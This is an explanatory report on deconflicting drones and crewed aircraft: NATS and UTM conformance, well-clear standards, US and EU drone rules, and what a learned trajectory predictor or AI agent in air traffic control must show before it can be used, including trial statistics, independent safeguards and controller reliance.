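Drones flying out of their pilots' sight need a way to avoid each other without a controller. UAS traffic management (UTM) is a set of services through which operators exchange flight plans. In NASA's version, described in *Strategic Deconfliction Performance*, each operator declares one or more four-dimensional volumes before take-off. These are blocks of airspace with a start and end time. If two volumes overlap, one operator replans or the two negotiate shared use. This process is called strategic deconfliction and is the first layer of protection.

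The volume has to be large enough to cover the prediction error, much of which is in timing. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (Kandoria, Kim and Samyal, 2026) puts the arrival uncertainty at 2 to 3 minutes for flights of 15 to 45 minutes. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 1.8 km of its route in two minutes.

Their method for calculating this uncertainty treats the errors on successive legs as independent. Suppose a drone flies fifteen one-minute legs at 15 metres per second, with a typical speed error of 1 metre per second on each. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the arrival time has a standard deviation of about 15 seconds. If the same unexpected headwind lasts for the whole flight, the errors add up and the standard deviation is about 60 seconds.

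### Staying inside the volume

A declared volume protects a drone only while the drone is inside it. Conformance monitoring compares the drone's position with its volume and warns when the drone leaves. ASTM's drone traffic standard, F3548-21, includes this service, along with strategic conflict detection and a check on how well flights conform overall.

If every drone is inside its volume 95% of the time and drones leave their volumes independently, at least one drone in any pair is outside almost 10% of the time. Similarly, if 90% of drones share their plans, both drones do so in only 81% of pairs. Evans, Egorov and colleagues (2023) used simulations to study how sensitive safety is to the rates of conformance and participation. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* derives the conditions under which too many flights deviate from their plans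 for strategic coordination alone to meet the safety target.

A learned forecast could trigger a warning before a drone crosses a boundary. A drone flying at 15 metres per second towards a boundary 75 metres away will cross it in five seconds, which is within the range of forecast lengths in published drone tests. At that speed, a 6-metre error along the track would shift the predicted crossing time by only 0.4 seconds.

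### Detect-and-avoid and "well clear"

Right-of-way rules grew out of the idea that pilots "see and be seen", according to the *A54 Final Report* (2021) by ASSURE, a US university research alliance. A drone has no pilot on board, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system to find other aircraft and steer clear of them. ASSURE concluded that the existing rules can apply to drones but need updating for these systems.

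Staying "well clear" used to be a matter of pilots' judgement. Standards for uncrewed aircraft turn it into numbers:

| Uncrewed aircraft | Standard | Horizontal | Vertical | Time threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | ASTM F3442 | 2,000 ft (610 m) | 250 ft (76 m) | None |
| Large, en route | RTCA DO-365 | 4,000 ft (1,219 m) | 450 ft (137 m) | 35 s |
| Large, near an airport | RTCA DO-365 | 1,500 ft (457 m) | 450 ft (137 m) | None |

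These distances apply between a drone and a crewed aircraft. As with separation minima, the aircraft are well clear if either the horizontal or the vertical condition holds.

The time threshold makes the en-route distance grow with speed. For two aircraft at distance $r$ that are closing at speed $c$, the standard calculates

$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,c}$$

where $D$ is 4,000 feet. The aircraft lose well clear if this time falls to 35 seconds while their predicted horizontal miss distance is below 4,000 feet and their vertical distance is below 450 feet. At a closing speed of 400 knots, that happens 4 nautical miles apart. A large uncrewed aircraft can therefore lose well clear because of a forecast, long before the other aircraft is close.

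### The rules in December 2026

The US has no final rule yet for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the draft had been under federal review since 10 July, and that on 3 December the FAA had four days left to meet its legal deadline.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* summarises the August 2025 proposal for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Drones would fly at or below 400 feet and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg). Companies called automated data service providers could keep drones apart from each other, and the drones would detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. The fact sheet gives no accuracy or conformance figure and leaves the technical requirements for these services to industry standards. The providers would also need FAA certification, according to Flying's *Breaking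 Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

Some operators already use drone traffic services under exemptions. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* calls for providers of conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted test system.

The most disputed part of the proposal is right of way. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) reopened the question in January. Drones would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft was broadcasting its position, was taking off or landing, or was flying in the busier Class B or C airspace around major airports or over the most densely populated areas. In that airspace and over those areas, drones would also have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

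More than half of about 3,100 comments discussed right of way. Many commenters objected to making crewed aircraft yield, and some called the detection equipment too expensive and unproven. Many others wanted wider use of ADS-B or cheaper portable transmitters. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

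Since January 2023, Europe's U-space regulation, (EU) 2021/664, has required drone operators to get an authorisation for each flight in airspace that a member state designates as U-space. A service provider checks the request against other authorised flights and states how far the drone may deviate from its plan. Conformance monitoring is compulsory only where the member state requires it. Each state sets performance requirements for its U-space areas after a risk assessment, so the tolerated error can differ between areas.

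### A drone and a light aeroplane

Suppose a drone flying at 15 metres per second and a light aeroplane flying at 60 metres per second (117 knots) approach each other head-on at the same height, closing at 75 metres per second. The drone's sensor detects the aeroplane at 3.5 km, and the drone then turns 90 degrees and flies out of the aeroplane's path.

| Step | Time | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
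| First detection | 0 s | 3,500 m |
| Software confirms the track | 5 s | 3,125 m |
| Software chooses a manoeuvre and the drone turns | 2 s | 2,975 m |
| Closest approach | 47 s | 722 m |

The small-drone standard requires 610 metres, so the margin is 112 metres. Any of these errors would use it up:

- The aeroplane's track lies 115 metres further towards the drone's escape side than predicted.
- The aeroplane's heading is 2.3 degrees off, towards the same side.
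- The drone starts its turn 6 seconds late, or the sensor overestimates the distance by 460 metres.

A light aeroplane in a standard turn of 3 degrees per second changes its heading by 2.3 degrees in less than a second. The drone's software can respond to the turn, but the drone is only a quarter as fast as the aeroplane.

Only the relative position matters, so the same 115-metre margin applies if a ground system has to predict the drone's path. Published average errors for drones, about 6 and 27 metres after five seconds, are well within that margin. But the manoeuvre takes 47 seconds, and if those errors kept growing at the same rate, they would reach about 60 and 250 metres. The smaller is about half the margin and the larger is more than twice it. Because these are averages, some individual errors would be larger.

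Descending takes less time. At 5 metres per second, the drone drops 250 feet in 15 seconds, so it could wait until the aeroplane is 1.75 km away instead of 2.5 km. But from the proposed 400-foot ceiling, it would end up at 150 feet, where there may be trees and buildings.

### Adding the error to the minimum

If planners know how large the errors can be, they can add them to the required distance. Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi (2026), in *Plan-and-Avoid*, do this with one bound for each aircraft's position error, $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_2$. With $R$ as the minimum horizontal distance and $\hat r$ as the estimated one, their software requires

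$$\hat r > R + \bar e_1 + \bar e_2$$

If the two errors exceed their bounds with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that the aircraft are actually closer than $R$ is at most $p_1+p_2$. Unlike the bell-curve formula for conflict probability, this limit holds for any error distribution, even if the errors are correlated. But it applies only to a single moment, so the chance that the aircraft come closer than $R$ at some point during an encounter can be higher.

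Tekaslan and colleagues took their bounds from FAA certification requirements for avionics, using 304 feet for the aircraft with priority and either 0.3 or 1 nautical mile for each of the others. Adding these bounds would raise the horizontal minimum for small drones from 2,000 feet to about 4,100 or 8,400 feet. The lower of their vertical bounds, 160 feet per aircraft, would raise the vertical minimum from 250 to 570 feet, so a drone below 400 feet could never be vertically clear of an aeroplane at 500 feet.

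Tests of the method simulated an aircraft that had lost its engine and had to glide to a landing amid recorded traffic around Washington, D.C. The planner found a conflict-free path in 60% of more than 900 simulated emergencies, compared with 50.4% for a simpler geometric method. For the remaining conflicts, the software did not change the gliding aircraft's path and instructed other aircraft to wait on the ground, change speed or altitude, fly a longer path or divert.

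It found a solution for all 575 conflicts, and 93.5% of the instructions came at least 35 seconds ahead, the DO-365 threshold. The shortest warning was 7.7 seconds. About 18% of the solutions were diversions, with an average path of 23 nautical miles. Tekaslan and colleagues left the resulting delays to future work.

The method assumes that surrounding aircraft share their planned positions and times, and its bounds for those aircraft do not grow with look-ahead time. If a learned forecast replaced the shared plan, the bounds would have to grow with look-ahead time, and so would the required distances.

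### Air taxis among airliners near Seoul

Another approach is to predict many possible paths and keep away from all of them. In *Toward Safe Integration of UAM in Terminal Airspace*, Cho and Choi (2025) simulated air taxis flying from Incheon airport towards central Seoul, past the busy Gimpo airport. They tested four routes at 1,500 to 3,000 feet.

A generative model trained on about a week of traffic used 60 seconds of each airliner's track to sample 100 possible paths for the next 60 seconds. If any sampled path came within 2,500 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of the air taxi's planned path, the software looked for a safer speed. The air taxi could stop in the air if necessary.

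On one route at 2,000 feet, speed changes cut the share of flights that came closer than 2,500 feet horizontally from 16.9% to zero. Across all routes, nearly every flight with speed changes stayed above that limit, and the few exceptions were at 3,000 feet. On the route nearest Gimpo, some departing airliners had not been airborne long enough to supply 60 seconds of track, so their predicted paths could appear just seconds before a loss of separation.

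The closest sampled path ended 11 metres from the true position, compared with 474 metres for the single path from the best recurrent network. The paper labels these figures as kilometres, but an airliner cannot fly 474 km in a minute. The 11 metres is a best-of-K error, which counts only the closest of the sampled paths, so it is weak evidence about safety.

Reacting to any one of the 100 sampled paths is cautious, because a manoeuvre with a 1% probability has a 63% chance of appearing in at least one of them. This caution probably contributed to the median delays of 10.4% to 13.6%. On a 20-minute flight, that is 2 to 3 minutes, as much as the arrival uncertainty that Kandoria and colleagues describe. Avoiding airliners in flight could therefore make an air taxi miss the time slots in the plan it shared before take-off.

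### What larger buffers cost

Larger buffers leave room for fewer drones, and the number that fit at one height is inversely proportional to the square of the spacing. Suppose drones at the same height must stay 50 metres apart (an invented minimum), and planners add an error bound for each drone to that distance.

| Error bound per drone | Spacing | Most drones per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
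| 0 m | 50 m | 460 |
| 10 m | 70 m | 240 |
| 30 m | 110 m | 95 |
| 100 m | 250 m | 18 |

These are upper limits for drones packed as tightly as possible in a single layer, and moving traffic would need more room. The proportions still show that far fewer drones fit in the same area when the error bound is 30 metres instead of 10.

Timing errors have a similar effect where routes cross. If a drone needs 10 seconds to pass through a crossing but its arrival time is uncertain by two minutes either way, the operator has to reserve the crossing for 250 seconds. Only 14 drones an hour can then use it. Kandoria and colleagues cite research in which airliners' flight management systems met a required arrival time to within 10 to 30 seconds. If drones could reliably arrive within 10 seconds of the required time, each would need a reservation of only 30 seconds, and 120 an hour could use the crossing.

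## What must a learned predictor show before it can be used in air traffic control?

Before a learned predictor can help keep aircraft apart, its developers must show how large its errors get in the traffic it was built for, and that the system detects when traffic no longer matches those conditions. Trials alone cannot prove that it is safe enough, because that would take hundreds of millions of flight hours. The FAA already uses an AI system to plan traffic flow, but the UK provider NATS's AI agents for controlling aircraft were still a research project in early 2026.

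### What is in use and what is still on trial

*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C. on 21 September and announced on 10 November that it would expand the system to all 22 US en route centres. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find congestion before it develops. FAA specialists send its scheduling recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them on, and local managers decide whether to follow them. Controllers remain responsible for separation. A wrong forecast could therefore delay flights or overload a sector, but several people see the advice before any flight is changed.

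According to the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by November, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, or 30 hours of flying in total over seven weeks. These savings are relative to routes the flights did not take, so they are partly a forecast.

In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If the evaluation began at launch, it would end on 20 December, 40 days after the FAA announced the national expansion.

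Arrival advice affects separation more directly, because it influences the landing order and the speeds that controllers assign. But controllers still check the distance between aircraft, so an arrival time that is two minutes off mostly reduces efficiency.

Tools that support separation have changed less. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that operational tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them. EUROCONTROL's ARGOS comes closest to automating controllers' decisions, but it was still a prototype in January 2026 and uses hand-written rules instead of machine learning.

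NATS is exploring the same problem in Project Bluebird, with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The partners have built a digital twin of London's en route airspace, a simulation based on real traffic data, in which AI agents give instructions to simulated aircraft. The learned climb and descent models by Hodgkin, Pepper and colleagues come from this project. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) describes the project as a long-term research partnership. In autumn 2025, NATS used the twin's technology in its assessments of trainee controllers, its first use in live recruitment.

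### What regulators ask for

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. They build on an earlier concept paper that sorts AI by how much it does on its own. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works with them as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no supervision. A trajectory predictor that informs a controller would probably be Level 1, while Bluebird's agents fall between Levels 2 and 3.

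Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, but it is a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for specific areas of aviation.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been writing a joint standard for developing aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Such a standard gives developers an agreed process and lets regulators check their work against it.

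| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and more AI techniques | Draft released for comment |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Three-month consultation opened November 2025 |
| EUROCAE ED-324 / SAE ARP6983 | Development process for products with machine learning | Still a draft in 2025 |
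| FAA *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* | Principles and plans, with no binding requirements | Published 2024 |

The FAA's roadmap separates models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FAA and EASA consider real-time learning incompatible with current certification.

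This could be a problem for the particle filter that Pepper and colleagues tested, which updates its forecast at every radar return. Regulators might treat it like an ordinary tracking filter, because its library of past flights stays fixed and it re-estimates only a few numbers for each aircraft. But Keane and colleagues expect that updating the twin with live data would require continuous validation.

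### From operating domain to live monitoring

Keane and colleagues apply EASA's guidance to the Bluebird twin, including its trajectory predictor. They are building an assurance case, which breaks a general claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence each needs. They do not yet claim that the twin satisfies this case. The case covers accuracy and realism rather than safety, because the twin is for training and testing agents.

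A learned predictor first needs a defined operating domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The twin's domain is civil traffic in London's en route airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, excluding emergencies and military and police flights. The training data narrow the domain further, since the predictor learned from flights between July and September 2019.

Software must be able to check these limits on a live flight. Keane and colleagues suggest clustering past flights and drawing a boundary around each cluster, because checking one quantity at a time is not enough. A climb of 600 feet per minute may be normal for a small turboprop but very unusual for a lightly loaded jet.

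Data quality is the next requirement, and some errors are hard to spot. If two aircraft are recorded under one callsign, the track appears to jump between them at impossible speeds, and a cleaning program may delete valid reports. Records of controllers' clearances can also be wrong. The system NATS uses sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now", so a simulated aircraft would start descending too early. Keane and colleagues correct the label by using radar data to measure how long the pilot waited.

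The twin also simplifies some instructions. It treats "speed 250 knots or greater" as exactly 250 knots, so an aircraft that speeds up to 280 knots, as its clearance allows, would be 2.5 nautical miles ahead of its forecast after five minutes. The twin does not yet support holding patterns.

For accuracy, Keane and colleagues require the predictor's average forecast to beat BADA, the standard performance model, by a statistically significant margin. It must do this for each aircraft type and manoeuvre separately, so that good results for Boeing 737s cannot offset bad ones for turboprops. This is a sensible minimum, but a predictor could beat BADA on average and still miss more conflicts than BADA does.

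The requirement for realistic uncertainty has no set threshold yet. For descending 737-800s, the twin's simulated descent times differed from real ones by 32 seconds on average, even when both sets were paired in order from shortest to longest. At 2,000 feet per minute, an aircraft descends more than 1,000 feet in that time. For now, Keane and colleagues are guided by whether the simulated and real distributions look similar and whether new versions improve on old ones. For operational use, they would add stricter thresholds, a search for ways the model can fail, and limits on extreme errors instead of average ones.

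A robustness test should feed the predictor the faults it will encounter in use, such as late reports, missing reports, a slowly drifting position or a wrong clearance. The forecast should either stay within its limits or come with a warning. Petit and colleagues did part of this by testing FlowATC with sparser reports, but they retrained the model each time, which a live system could not do when reports suddenly stop.

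After deployment, the provider has to keep comparing forecasts with what aircraft do. A ten-minute forecast can be checked only ten minutes later, and detecting a gradual decline takes longer. If new procedures reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to 89%, a simple statistical test needs about 160 independent flights to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop. Collecting that many could take a day for a common aircraft type, but almost three months for one that flies twice a day.

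### Why a trial cannot prove very low risk

ICAO's usual target is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the target, that chance must be no more than 5% at the target rate:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{5\times10^{-9}} \approx 600 \text{ million hours}$$

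Karp and Iannotta report that UK controllers handle up to 8,000 aircraft a day. If each spends an hour in UK airspace, the trial would take 205 years. A single accident would extend it to about 950 million hours, or 325 years, even if the predictor met the target. Strictly, engineers would have to restart the trial each time they retrained the model.

A 90-day trial in the same traffic would produce 720,000 flight hours. Even if there were no accidents, the accident rate could still be as high as 4 per million hours, more than 800 times the target. Such a trial can reveal common faults and measure average errors, but an accident-free result provides almost no evidence that the predictor meets the target.

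Simulation is faster. The Bluebird twin can run at up to 200 times real time, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, so it could simulate 205 years of traffic in about a year. But the simulated aircraft behave as the twin's models predict. If those models never produce a sudden descent after a loss of cabin pressure, the simulation will not include one, however long it runs.

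### What independent protections change

A controller or a collision avoidance system may catch the predictor's errors, so the predictor does not have to meet the whole target alone. An error is dangerous if it would cause an accident unless something else intervened. Suppose the controller misses 1 in 100 dangerous errors, and collision avoidance independently fails in 1 in 100 of those cases. The table shows how much testing the predictor then needs, if its errors may account for all the accidents the target allows.

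| Other protections | Dangerous errors allowed | Hours needed without one | Time in UK traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 per billion hours | 600 million | 205 years |
| One | 5 per 10 million hours | 6 million | 2 years |
| Both | 5 per 100,000 hours | 60,000 | 8 days |

With two modest protections, the testing time needed falls from two centuries to about a week. In practice the test would take longer, because the target must also cover other hazards. The test also has to recognise dangerous errors that don't lead to an accident.

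The time saved depends entirely on the safeguards being independent of the predictor. A controller who relies on the predictor's display may not look closely at two aircraft that it shows as safely separated. If the controller therefore misses every such error, collision avoidance is the only safeguard left, and the eight days become two years.

Protections that run on separate software can also fail together if they share data. TCAS II, the established collision avoidance system, measures the distance to another aircraft itself but gets the altitude from that aircraft's transponder. Secondary radar uses the same altitude. If a transponder reports an altitude 1,000 feet too high, the predictor, the controller's screen and TCAS can all show two aircraft as vertically separated when they are level with each other. A false satellite position can cause errors in both a predictor and a conflict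 alert if both rely on ADS-B. A provider therefore has to trace each protection back to its sensors before multiplying failure rates.

### Shadow operation, checks and fallback

In shadow operation, the new predictor runs on live data beside the existing one, but controllers do not see its output. Engineers can compare the two on the same flights and measure delays and data gaps without risk to traffic. Karp and Iannotta describe NATS's plan to run this kind of trial in 2026 with a Bluebird agent. Data would flow only out of the operations room, and the agent would instruct digital copies of the aircraft while human controllers handled the real ones.

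Shadow operation usually cannot check a forecast of what would happen without intervention, because the real aircraft follow the human controllers' instructions. Also, once an agent turns a digital aircraft that the real controller left alone, the digital twin's predictor generates the rest of its path, so an error in the predictor could make the agent look better or worse than it is.

A physics-based check can catch impossible forecasts. The BADA-based climb model in *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* discards any path that climbs at less than 500 feet per minute, the UK minimum, at even one radar return. The researchers argue that this design fits existing verification methods better than a network that predicts positions directly.

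Many wrong forecasts are physically possible, so a check against physical limits will not catch them. For example, a climbing aircraft can either level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft or continue through the other's altitude. The check can also reject a correct forecast, because an aircraft with engine trouble may be climbing at only 300 feet per minute. A live system should therefore warn the controller when an aircraft's actual climb rate falls below the limit.

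A learned predictor needs a fallback for flights outside its operating domain, and the simplest is the existing predictor with wider margins. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* notes that conflict detection often already puts conservative bounds around a single forecast, so the software could widen these bounds when it switches to the fallback. This works only if the domain check detects in time that a flight has left the domain. Providers also have to plan for many flights leaving the domain together, for example when a storm closes the usual routes, because controllers would get more nuisance alerts just when they were busiest.

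How the two predictors are combined matters as much as their accuracy. If the system alerts whenever either one finds a conflict, it catches every conflict the existing system would catch, even if the learned predictor is poor, but it also produces more nuisance alerts. If the learned predictor can instead cancel the existing system's alerts, it can reduce nuisance alerts, but one wrong forecast can hide a real conflict. Adding alerts is therefore a much safer first use than cancelling them, although better forecasts would help controllers most by cancelling alerts.

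### How controllers respond to wrong predictions

A controller may ignore correct alerts after too many false ones, or trust a wrong forecast. The evidence for the first problem is mixed. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied 495 alerts at US en route centres, of which almost half were false. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored real ones or responded to them later. Controllers had often acted before the alert. Such short-range alerts confirm what a controller may already see, so the result may not apply to a forecast 15 minutes ahead.

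Metzger and Parasuraman found the second problem in simulations reported in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). A reliable conflict-detection aid improved experienced controllers' performance and reduced their workload. But when the aid was imperfect, they detected one particular conflict better without it. This supports the concern that a controller using a predictor is not a fully independent check on it.

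Explanations might help. In its guidance, EASA asks for them at a level of detail that suits the user and the time available, and the Bluebird display highlights the aircraft that influenced an agent's decision. For a trajectory forecast, the most useful explanation may be the assumption behind it, such as "levels off at 30,000 feet as cleared". A controller needs only a second or two to compare that with the last instruction. An explanation could also make a wrong forecast more convincing, so it needs testing on both wrong and correct forecasts.

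The predictor's assumption about future instructions also has to match how controllers work. Carvell and colleagues explain that NATS teaches trainees to keep aircraft separated even if nobody issues another instruction. A model trained to predict the turn a controller will order next conflicts with this rule, because it can show two aircraft as safe when they will stay separated only if the controller orders that turn.

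Carvell and colleagues have adapted NATS's basic training course to test AI agents, with instructors grading safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Richard Cannon of NATS says in *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers, that the agents failed their first exam. In one case, the developers had limited how far ahead an agent could plan so that it could keep up in real time, and its long-term planning suffered. Cannon attributes this to limited processing power, not the agent's logic, but a live system would have to meet the same time limits.

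These exams test the agent, so they do not measure how often a controller would catch its mistakes. Researchers could test the assumption that controllers miss no more than 1 dangerous error in 100 by mixing wrong forecasts into realistic simulator sessions. To support it with 95% confidence, controllers would have to catch 299 wrong forecasts without missing any. The wrong forecasts would have to be rare in each session, because controllers who expect an error every few minutes will watch more closely than they would on an ordinary shift.
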